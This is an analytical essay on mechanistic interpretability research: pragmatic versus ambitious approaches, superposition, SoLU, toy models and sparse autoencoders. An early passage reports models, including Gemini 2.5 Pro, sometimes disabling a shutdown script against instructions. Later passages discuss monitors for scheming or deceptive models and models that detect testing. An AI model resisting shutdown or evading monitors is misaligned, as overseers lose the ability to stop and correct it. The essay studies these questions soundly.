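Another reason for the change was Nanda's experience with sparse autoencoders. His team worked on them for much of 2024 and spent the first half of the year trying to improve their scores for reproducing a model's activations. Nanda thought he had learned little from this, because nobody knew how much a slightly better score mattered. He learned more once the team asked what sparse autoencoders could be used for. They were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

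The team also investigated a report that models sometimes resist being shut down. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining the model's internals. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still resisted occasionally after the same clarification.

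The team concluded from such cases that researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, probing and steering, and develop something more complicated only when these fail. It calls this rule "method minimalism". It advises people who prefer to follow their curiosity to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that shows whether they have found anything.

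Nanda and his colleagues still give the earlier work a good deal of credit. It showed that models plan ahead and that they represent whether they know facts about a person or place. Researchers made the second discovery using sparse autoencoders, and they could make a model invent facts or admit ignorance by steering with the features they found. The team also thinks that years of studying models' internals taught people skills they now use elsewhere. It calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and does not want it to stop.

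The best of the three cases is good evidence for simple methods but weaker evidence for choosing a test task at the start, so it fits the new rules less neatly than the DeepMind team's summary suggests. By the team's own description, Lindsey's group started by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, rather than by choosing a proxy task. Lindsey considers objective tasks valuable as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research.

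Timing also matters to the charge against Olah. The team says it changed course partly because models have become much more interesting to study. Before 2025, researchers had seen only minor signs that models could tell when they were being tested. A pragmatic researcher in 2020 could not have worked on that problem, because no model had it. Complete understanding may have been a reasonable aim in the field's first years, even if it is a poor one for most of its members now.

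Hendrycks was less forgiving in his reply below the DeepMind post. He thanked Nanda for publicly changing course but said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable, and he blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. He deserves some credit for consistency, since he had left interpretability out of his own list of unsolved safety problems years before. Genius worship is harder to accept as an explanation, because Nanda took up the ambitious plan while thinking it had a good chance of failing.

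### The defence of complete understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, answered within a week in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking only for himself. He compared the simpler methods to debugging a program by making it print messages as it runs, each of which gives a little information. The resulting picture may be misleading. A proper debugger shows the programmer what is happening inside, including mistakes nobody thought to look for. He expected the difference to matter most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model could be either honest or scheming.

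His other main argument was that the first very powerful AI systems will probably differ from current ones, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who knows why the method works has a better chance of foreseeing the failure.

Gao argued that ambitious work does provide feedback. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace its real activations with those the explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs as well. They can also disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Existing methods score zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so he believes there is plenty of progress left to measure.

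He pointed to the circuit for names that Casper had criticized. That circuit used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out much of the network. Gao's team now explains behaviours of about the same complexity with half a dozen channels and neurons, and tests the explanation somewhat more strictly. This is a large improvement, but his team trained new models with very few connections to make them readable, whereas Wang and colleagues explained an existing model. Gao guesses that the technique could extend to existing models. Nanda's team sees no sign that models designed to be readable will become cheap enough to compete with the most advanced ones.

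A reader of Gao's post argued that when developers use a warning sign to decide which models to keep, they also favour models that misbehave without showing it. Every method faces this problem, but researchers who understand the cause of a fault can correct the cause and may not have to rely on the sign. The shutdown case illustrates the risk, because its explanation came from written reasoning that the model had made no effort to disguise.

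*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the use of test tasks more directly. It describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers have learned about a model and one for whether they improved a chosen measure. Both matter, but projects continue based on the second, so in practice it replaces the first. Researchers then put great effort into looking inside models but are, in the post's words, "judged like a pragmatist". The post recommends committing fully to one purpose or the other.

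Ngo made a related point in a comment on the DeepMind post. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but its members disagree about how many. They expect too many to do so anyway, because most researchers enjoy it. They also reply that a test task can measure understanding, such as searching for a hidden objective or making any surprising prediction about how a model will respond to a change.

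This reply removes much of the conflict between the two measures of success, but the length of the trial is still a problem. Olah spent about three years on ideas that mostly failed. The DeepMind team allows a researcher to extend a two-week exploration, but recommends doing so only once without a task to show for it. This rule will usually save time, because most projects that fail after a month would also fail after three years, but it would probably have stopped the circuits program before it began.

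### Out of reach, or not needed

Some critics hold that complete understanding is impossible in principle, since a network could hide a behaviour as securely as a cipher hides a message. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies that such networks can exist, but that training probably doesn't produce them. Training has to find algorithms step by step, and those it can find this way are probably far less cryptic than the worst ones imaginable. This argument leaves complete understanding possible but doesn't show how to achieve it.

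The practical obstacles are more worrying. When researchers disable one component of a model, others often compensate, so the experiment understates what the component did. Modern systems also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so an explanation must cover much more. Researchers have explained only a small share of the computation so far. Nanda's team considers near-complete reverse engineering far out of reach, and Gao concedes that full understanding may not be possible. Critics seem right for now that the goal is unreachable for the most advanced models, although nobody has shown that it will remain so.

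Whether complete understanding is needed depends on how safe a model has to be. The guarantee Olah hoped for in "Interpretability Dreams" would require nearly complete understanding. In "Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI", Nanda points out that even someone who understood 99.9% of a model could miss a deceptive mechanism in the remaining 0.1%. In a model with 100 billion parameters, 0.1% is 100 million parameters.

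Improving the odds takes much less. If one monitor misses 20% of dangerous actions and a second misses 50%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 10%. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda values interpretability as a source of evidence whose errors differ from those of other methods. Wiblin describes the same hope in his introduction to their 2025 interview, saying that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through if other techniques fill the gaps. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports this more modest view, since Lindsey's team got a useful result with very incomplete knowledge of the model.

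The critics are right that many safety uses do not require complete understanding, but they have not shown that anything else can guarantee safety. Nanda doubts that any method will reliably safeguard against AI far more intelligent than people. He thinks people can decline to build such systems, deploy them and accept the risk, or leave the problem to automated researchers. If he is right, the failure of the ambitious plan is bad news for safety, and simpler methods do not make up for it.

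Most people in this dispute want both kinds of research to continue but disagree about how many researchers each should have. Casper wanted less exploratory work, Nanda's team wants the next person who joins the field to be pragmatic, and Gao fears that people are abandoning the larger goal too early. Whether the program drew too many researchers towards complete understanding depends on how many were really pursuing it. Nanda's team says this is hard to tell, because researchers often talked about the goal while working on something else.

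## Did the program change its mind when neurons proved hard to read?

Stubborn researchers help a science only if strong evidence can still change their minds, and Olah's group soon encountered such evidence. In 2020 the group studied networks mostly one neuron at a time, but when it turned to language models, most of the neurons had no clear meaning. Over the next four years it gave up the neuron as its basic unit, along with one of its plans for making neurons readable, but kept the idea that networks consist of parts a person can read.

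The program had always studied neurons partly for convenience, since "Zoom In" allowed a feature to be any direction in a layer's activations. Olah and colleagues already hoped to handle neurons with several meanings, either by "unfolding" a trained network into a larger one with a separate neuron for each feature, or by training networks in which such neurons never formed. Anthropic's group later tried both, so its changes of method followed earlier ideas and were not simply excuses invented after a failure.

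### Neurons designed to be read

A transformer alternates attention heads with layers of ordinary neurons. The group had reverse engineered small models with only attention heads by multiplying out the weights, so it never had to interpret the activations in between. This doesn't work for a layer of neurons, because each neuron applies a nonlinear step to the weighted sum of its inputs. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) admitted that they had put significant effort into the first such layer and made very little progress.

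They decided to build a model that would be easier to read. They compared themselves to engineers who have to reverse engineer a program but also get to design the computer it runs on. They changed the activation function, the step that turns a neuron's total into its output. Many transformers used a function called GeLU, a smooth version of the max(0, …) rule in image networks, which treats each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

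SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting by far the biggest shares. When each neuron's total is multiplied by its share, totals of 4, 0, 0 and 0 stay roughly the same, but totals of 1, 1, 1 and 1 each fall to ¼. A feature that sits on one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks. This should make the network more likely to represent each feature with its own neuron.

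The change seemed to make neurons much more readable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size. Models of up to about 50 billion parameters then performed about as well as ordinary ones.

To measure readability, the researchers examined 600 neurons, 60 from each of five ordinary models and five SoLU models. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading the passages that activated it most, without knowing which kind of model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

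The share of readable neurons in ordinary models stayed near a third from the smallest to the largest. This fits poorly with Olah's 2019 expectation that stronger models would form cleaner concepts and become easier to read. The evidence against him is weak, though, because a minute's inspection may not be enough to recognize the more sophisticated concepts of a large model.

Elhage and colleagues then noticed a problem with SoLU. When it shrinks a whole layer's outputs, LayerNorm enlarges them again. A feature spread thinly over many neurons can therefore still pass through the layer, as activations so small that someone studying the neurons would probably ignore them. One author checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right" in descriptions of body parts. He sorted around a thousand examples and found that after LayerNorm the weak activations were much more often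 unrelated to that meaning. He knew which examples were which, so he could have been biased, but the effect looked very large. The new models had more readable neurons, but the remaining features were probably harder to find than before, and someone who looked only at the readable neurons could easily believe they had seen everything.

Elhage and colleagues took these results as moderate evidence for superposition, because performance fell when features could not easily overlap and recovered when they could. They also conceded that researchers had treated superposition as the default explanation with little evidence, mainly because it seemed more plausible than the alternatives. *Interpretability isn't free*, a forum post about the same result, was more pessimistic and described a hint of "an insoluble core to the problem". The experiment supports either reading, since if overlapping features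 help a network perform well, they also make it hard to read.

A comment in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a forum discussion of the paper, warned that interpretability methods often convince their inventors and later turn out not to work as thought. This is a fair worry about the field, but here the inventors reported the main flaw themselves, in a note they later added to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure of readability. The measure covered only a neuron's strongest activations, and a neuron that has one meaning when it fires strongly may have several when it fires weakly.

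### Storing more features than there is room for

The superposition hypothesis requires that networks can represent more features than they have neurons, and nobody had yet shown this clearly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could comfortably dismiss the hypothesis if networks could not do this. They tested it on tiny networks with invented data, because nobody knows what the true features of a language model are.

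Each input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature's number is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into a shorter list h of m numbers and then recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each feature has a column in the table of weights W that gives its direction in the smaller space. Multiplying x by W adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its strength. Multiplying the result by Wᵀ measures how far it points along each feature's direction. The network then adds a constant bias b for each feature, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero.

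Training adjusts W and b to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

This is the squared error on every feature of every input, multiplied by the feature's importance Iᵢ. An error on a feature counts twice as much as the same error on a feature half as important. In a language model, an important feature would be one that helps a lot in predicting the next word.

Without the ReLU, the network stores the m most important features at right angles to each other and ignores the rest, however sparse they are. Adding the ReLU makes the result depend on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of different importance and two dimensions to store them in. When all the features were always active, it kept the two most important. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.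 At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Opposite pairs work because of the ReLU. If one feature of a pair is active, the other gets a negative reading, which the ReLU correctly turns into zero. The network makes a mistake only when both are active and cancel each other out, which rarely happens if the features are sparse. Extra features are useful but interfere with the ones already there, and this interference does less harm when features are sparser. In most of the experiments, the network jumped from one arrangement to another instead of changing smoothly.

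### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon shows both why superposition works and how it fails. Suppose five equally important features share two dimensions and each is active 5% of the time. The network places them at the corners of a regular pentagon, with 72° between neighbours. If each direction has length 1 and one feature is active at full strength, any other feature's reading is the cosine of the angle between the two. The table gives these readings, before the bias and the ReLU, for features A to E in order around the pentagon.

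| Feature | Only A active | A and C active | A and B active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.19 | 1.31 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.19 | −0.50 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.50 | −1.62 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only A is active, the correct answer is 1 for A and 0 for the others. The ReLU removes the negative readings for C and D, but A's neighbours, B and E, still read 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would cancel this, but it would also lower A's reading to 0.69. The network can compensate by making all the directions longer. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks used both a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

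When A and C are both active, each reads only 0.19, while B, which lies between them and is inactive, reads 0.62. With the bias of −0.31, A and C would disappear and the network would output only B. A later layer could not correct the mistake, because the directions of A and C add up to exactly the same point as B alone at a strength of 0.62.

This does the network little harm because it seldom happens. With five features that are each active 5% of the time, no feature is active on about 77% of inputs, exactly one is active on about 20%, and two or more are active on only about 2%. Neighbouring features such as A and B also cause less trouble when they are active together, because both readings are too high but no absent feature appears. Elhage and colleagues found that when features often occurred together and the network could not store them at right angles, it tended to place them side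 by side.

In a larger experiment, a model with 400 features and only 30 dimensions arranged the features in separate small shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this neatness was partly peculiar to their toy model. They also showed that a network can calculate with overlapping features as well as store them. They trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 numbers. Each absolute value normally takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 numbers. When the numbers were sparse, the network handled more than 20, with some errors.

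Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, repeated the basic experiments and got the same results. It is therefore well established that networks can use superposition, but this does not show that language models do. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much would carry over. They had also built separate, sparse features into the data, so the experiment assumed that such features exist and could not provide evidence that they do.

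### Why the group stopped trying to prevent superposition

The group at first expected that training models without overlapping features would be easier than working out the overlapping directions afterwards. It assumed that a model without superposition would perform worse but have readable neurons, which would make it useful for research.

Bricken and colleagues report that this assumption was wrong. They trained models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still had several meanings.

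A small example shows why. Suppose every text contains exactly one of four equally likely features, each feature has its own next word, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's word perfectly but splits its prediction evenly among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favors the lower loss, so it gives the neuron two meanings even though the features don't overlap.

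Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to a model's architecture would not produce a language model in which every neuron has one meaning. This is the clearest case of the group changing its mind. It had published a hopeful paper about such changes, then found a counterexample, explained it and stopped pursuing them. The finding also weakened one of the group's arguments, since a neuron with several meanings could no longer count by itself as a sign of superposition.

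### How a sparse autoencoder works

The group turned to sparse autoencoders, which look for overlapping directions in a model that has already finished training. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the activations x of one layer and calculates how active each of a long list of features is:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + a).

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from those features:

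x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here E is a table of weights, a and c are biases, and each d is the direction of one feature. The list of directions is the dictionary, and it usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Training adjusts E, a, c and the directions, while the language model itself stays as it is. The loss has two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The squared error pushes the autoencoder to rebuild the activations accurately. The other part is a penalty on the total activity of the features, weighted by λ. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making its directions very long and its feature activities very small.

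The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can describe the same activations in many ways. Suppose a model stores five features as the corners of a pentagon, and its activations lie exactly at corner B. An autoencoder that has learned the five directions could describe this point exactly as B at strength 1, or as the neighbouring corners A and C at strength 1.62 each. The total activity is 1 for B alone and 3.24 for the pair, so the penalty favours B. This is usually right, because sparse features seldom occur together. But if A and C really were both active at strength 1, the autoencoder would still report B, because the activations would be the same as for B at strength 0.62.

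Bricken and colleagues tried more powerful methods of finding such dictionaries, but they preferred the autoencoder, partly because it could handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might extract information from the activations that the model itself could not use. An autoencoder's encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own layers, so whatever it finds is probably available to the model too.

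### A model with 512 neurons

In "Towards Monosemanticity", Bricken and colleagues applied this method to what they called the simplest language model they profoundly did not understand. It had one layer of attention heads and one layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on the one with 4,096.

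The researchers had hoped to find a single number to measure how good a dictionary was, but they never found a satisfactory one. Instead they read through features to see whether they made sense, looked at how often each was active, checked how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations, and tested the method on synthetic data where they knew the right answer. Because they judged readability partly by eye while still adjusting the method, they risked adjusting it until they liked what they saw.

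They guarded against this by testing a few features in detail. One appeared to respond to Arabic script, which is easy to check because the script has its own characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% at high activations. The feature missed some Arabic text, such as the common prefix "al-", but another Arabic feature was active there.

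Bricken and colleagues then switched the feature off and found that the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. This is stronger evidence than the match with Arabic script, because the autoencoder was trained only on the activations, not on their effect on the model's output. If the feature had reflected only a pattern in the text, switching it off would not have changed the predictions. They also searched for an equivalent neuron and found none. The most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Finally, they trained a second model that differed only in its random starting values, made a dictionary for it, and found an Arabic feature whose activity correlated with the original's at 0.91.

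They acknowledged that they had chosen these features because they were easy to test. They argued separately that the typical feature was also readable, based partly on ratings by one author who did not know whether he was looking at a feature or a neuron. But they warned that a one-layer model may be unusually well suited to the method, because its features affect the output almost linearly.

A harder problem is that the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. This is odd if features are the basic units of a network. The smallest dictionary had one feature for "the" in mathematical writing, and larger ones split it into several, even though the model was the same. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular explanation of the paper, describes a feature for the word "God" that makes the model more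 likely to continue with "bless", "forbid" or "-zilla". The post suggests that a larger model would also split this feature, with one for the deity and another for the monster. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description, although they thought the similarity between their two models pointed to something real.

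### Millions of features in Claude

In May 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether sparse autoencoders would work on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They reported the results in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper that fell short of Casper's predictions. They applied the autoencoders to activations from about halfway through the model and produced three dictionaries, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

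On an average word or word fragment, fewer than 300 of these features were active, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well some features' proposed meanings matched the text that activated them. The text usually matched well when the activation was strong and less well when it was weak. The researchers also forced features to unnatural strengths. When they set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

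Features related to deception, bias or dangerous knowledge received a lot of attention. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that a model needs a concept of lying to understand a story about a liar, so having a feature for lying does not show that the model lies.

Templeton and colleagues' own account of what was missing is more useful for judging the program. Claude could name every borough of London, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of its 34 million features were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and they expected that finding the rest with the methods of the time would take much more computing power than training Claude had. They also suspected that some features were spread over several layers, so an autoencoder trained on one layer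 would capture only part of them. They still had no independent way to check whether a dictionary was right.

Four years earlier, Olah and colleagues had worked with about 10,000 neurons and could look at each one. The group now had millions of candidates for the basic units of a single layer and relied on another AI model to interpret many of them. The basic unit has kept changing since. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) breaks up a network's weights rather than its activations, and in the toy model of superposition it looks for one simple piece of the weights for each feature.

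### Could anything have refuted the core belief?

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos argued that every research program has a hard core of ideas that its members do not question. When an experiment contradicts their predictions, they adjust other assumptions around that core. He considered this reasonable as long as the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true. He thought a program was in trouble when its adjustments only explained away failures.

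The core belief of the circuits program is that a network's activations can be divided into separate features, each understandable on its own. Elhage and colleagues called this the most important property that a network's representations might have. Their belief that each feature is a direction in the activations is almost as central. Researchers could change the activation function, the choice of dictionary or their view of neurons without giving up either belief.

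The program did fairly well by Lakatos's standard. Superposition began as an explanation for unreadable neurons, and on its own it could have been an excuse. But it also implied that a layer should contain more readable directions than neurons, and that a search for sparse combinations should find them. Nobody knew in 2020 whether this would work in a language model, and to a considerable extent it did.

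The best test used the board game Othello. A group that included Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a transformer to predict legal moves and then looked for the state of the board in its activations. A probe with a hidden layer could read off whether each square was black, white or empty, and the researchers could change the model's moves by editing what the probe read. But a linear probe, which can only detect directions, failed, so the model seemed to be using features that were not directions.

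Olah suggested that the model might be using directions for a different set of features. Nanda independently had the same idea and tested it. He found that the model recorded squares as "my colour" or "my opponent's colour" rather than as black or white. The model predicts moves for both players, so the direction that means black on one move means white on the next, and a linear probe for black finds nothing consistent. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" worked, and editing the model's representation of the board along those directions changed its moves in the expected way. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Nanda wrote that the hypothesis had "faced genuine risk of falsification".

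He is right that the prediction went against the evidence at the time and turned out to be correct, but it was less risky than he suggests. Elhage and colleagues point out that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. If "mine" and "theirs" had failed, a believer could have proposed a third set of features, then a fourth. A failure would have counted against the hypothesis, but nobody had said how many failures would be enough to reject it.

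The lack of a firm definition of a feature makes this problem worse. Elhage and colleagues decided against defining a feature as any function of the input, because that would include meaningless mixtures such as "cat plus car". For the time being, they defined features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. If a neuron in one model makes no sense, someone using this definition can always say that a larger model would separate its meanings, and no experiment can examine every larger model.

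Early failures were also easy to excuse. When Sharkey, Braun and Millidge first tried sparse autoencoders on a small language model, their results were inconclusive, and they suggested that the autoencoders might have been too small or undertrained. Later work with more data showed that they were probably right, but they could have given the same explanation if the model had contained no features.

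Success is hard to interpret too. A sparse autoencoder will produce a dictionary for activations with any structure. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) supports research on the hypothesis but says it is unclear how much evidence for it the readable features found by dictionary learning provide. Text contains many recognizable patterns, such as Arabic script, and a dictionary might pick them up even if the model does not store them as separate units. The experiments that switched features off show that the directions affect the model's output, but a direction can do this without being one of the network's basic parts.

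Bricken and colleagues ran tests that could have failed. The dictionary's features might have been no easier to read than neurons. Switching them off might have had no sensible effect, or a second model might have produced a completely different set. Any of these results, if repeated across several models and dictionary sizes, would have been good evidence against the idea that features are basic units. But the researchers did not say in advance what they would conclude from such results.

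The group may have kept its core belief partly because it could see no way to work without it. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they knew of no way to understand the enormous space of a model's possible states unless they could divide it into independent parts. This is a good reason to look for such parts, but not evidence that they exist. The group followed Olah's advice to work as though the problem were solvable. He had also advised stepping back at times. The group publicly reconsidered its methods several times, but there is less sign that it reconsidered its core belief.

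Very small networks could have given the program a reason to change its mind. Jermyn, Templeton and others wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread that they had started dictionary learning on simple networks that recognize handwritten digits, which they expected to be easier than language models. They knew of no account of how even these networks work. If tiny networks that do a simple job remain unreadable after serious effort, the most natural explanation may be that some networks have no readable parts.

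The curve detectors had already established by 2020 that networks contain some readable units. But the program depends on the much stronger claim that nearly everything a network does comes from such units. Failing to find a particular feature can't refute that claim, but measurements of what the features leave out could count against it. If feature dictionaries became many times larger and the unexplained part of a model's activations stopped shrinking, or if that part mattered more for the model's behaviour than its size suggested, the sensible conclusion would be that much of the network is not made of features. For this to be a fair test, researchers would have to say beforehand how large a dictionary they are willing to try.

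## Was superposition the right central problem?

Superposition became the field's central problem because it seemed to block the rest of the field's work. If a network spreads each feature over many neurons, nobody can read its circuits without first separating the features. From 2023, the main tool for separating them was the sparse autoencoder, which several groups tested against much simpler tools in 2025. In October 2026, a "Zoom In" co-author went further and argued that most neurons had never needed separating.

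### Autoencoders against simple baselines

Readable features from an autoencoder are evidence about a model only if an untrained model would not yield them too. In a 2025 study, revised in January 2026, researchers replaced the trained weights of language models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. They scored the features in the usual automated way, in which one language model describes a feature and a test measures how well the description picks out the text that activates it. On average, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones.

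A random network can't predict text, but its activations for the word "Paris" are still similar each time and different from those for "the". An autoencoder can therefore find a "Paris" feature that comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned. The researchers suggested that text may already have many sparse, overlapping properties, which random networks largely preserve. They accepted that some features of trained models clearly reflect something the model learned, but the usual average scores often don't distinguish those features from the rest. The result does little to weaken the evidence for Anthropic's Arabic feature, because switching that feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic, which a random network can't do. It does more to weaken claims that rest on how many features have a readable description.

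Nanda's team at DeepMind tested autoencoders on a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user has harmful intentions. The team compared a linear probe trained on the model's activations with one that could use only the autoencoder's features. Supporters of autoencoders had hoped that cleaner features would help most with kinds of prompt missing from the training examples, where an ordinary probe might have learned some accidental pattern. The ordinary probe did better there too, and was almost perfect. Autoencoders trained on chat data closed about half the gap. The result was a large part of why the team cut back its research on autoencoders.

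AxBench, a benchmark that researchers mostly at Stanford published in January 2025, tested steering as well as detection. The researchers took hundreds of concepts and tried to make Google's Gemma 2 models bring each one into their answers to ordinary requests. Another language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appeared, whether the answer dealt with the request, and whether it read fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that talked fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignored the request would score 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Fine-tuning came next, and the autoencoders were far behind. The autoencoders were also worse at detecting concepts than a simple method based on the difference between average activations with and without the concept.

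Defenders of autoencoders usually call such comparisons unfair, because a probe gets labelled examples of the concept it will be tested on, while an autoencoder has to find its features before anyone says which ones will matter. On this view, autoencoders are best used to find things nobody knew to look for, and DeepMind's team agrees that they are good at this. Defenders can add that "harmful intent" is a human category, which a model may build out of several of its own. Both replies are reasonable, but they fall short of the hope researchers had in 2023 that these features were the network's real units. It would be odd if real units gave less control over a model than a crude average does.

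### Features that curve

Superposition could be a real problem even if sparse autoencoders are a poor tool for addressing it. Networks might store features in superposition that autoencoders separate badly, possibly because of the features' shape. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, an interpretability startup, explained a shift from sparse autoencoders towards the geometric structure of a model's activations.

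Autoencoders are built on the assumption that each feature is a straight direction, more or less active. Some concepts don't fit this. The days of the week repeat, so a model might place them around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Nanda's small network did something similar when it added numbers by combining rotations. Here the meaning depends on the position on the circle, which no single direction captures.

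Suppose a model represents a circle in two dimensions, and an autoencoder approximates it with 12 evenly spaced directions, one active at a time. The directions are 30° apart, so a point halfway between two of them is 15° from each, and the autoencoder misses sin²15°, or about 7%, of its squared length. With 24 directions, it misses at most 1.7%. A bigger dictionary always reduces this error, though the model still has only one circle. The researcher sees 24 features with slightly different meanings and nothing to show that they form a ring. This could be one reason features keep splitting as dictionaries grow.

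Curvature is compatible with superposition, since circles can overlap just as straight directions can. But it counts against the idea that an unordered list of directions is the right final description of a network, and bigger autoencoders would not fix that problem.

### Messy neurons and crowded space

The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways for a neuron to have several meanings without superposition, although researchers have often treated the two as one problem. The simplest needs only two neurons and two features. If the features point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), they are at right angles and don't interfere, but each neuron responds to both. There are no more features than neurons, and rotating the axes by 45° aligns each feature with its own axis. A network might also use nonlinear features, such as a circle, or build its responses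 out of parts without having separate features.

Conversely, even if every neuron were perfectly clean, there could still be superposition in the space that connects them. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, which all write their results into the same list of 1,600 numbers that each layer passes to the next. That is 192 neurons for every number in the list. If most of those neurons have meanings of their own, the directions they write along must overlap, however easy each neuron is to read.

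We can ask separately whether neurons mix unrelated things, whether some part of a network has more features than dimensions, and whether researchers need to train a second model before they can study the network. The field tended to answer yes to all three together. The challenge of October 2026 was mainly to the first and third answers.

### The cat-and-car neuron, read again

Many people learned of the problem through a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Astral Codex Ten, for example, presented it as the puzzle that led researchers to the toy models of superposition. Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the original examples at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, says that he and his colleagues misread the neuron. He makes this argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of 15 October 2026 that he calls a working hypothesis.

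He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the front of a bullet train also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't fire for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose that different objects share.

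The V explanation is better than a clever caption because it covers pictures of things that are neither cats nor cars and also predicts which pictures should not activate the neuron. Still, people are very good at finding a common theme in any small set of images. The strictest test would be to draw new shapes, write down how strongly the neuron should respond to each, and only then measure its responses.

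Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they have in common. This makes the disagreement narrower than the headlines suggested. Later neurons could use the V as weak evidence for a cat in one place and for a car in another. Whether that is one job with two uses or two jobs depends on what counts as related, and "Zoom In" gives no rule for deciding that.

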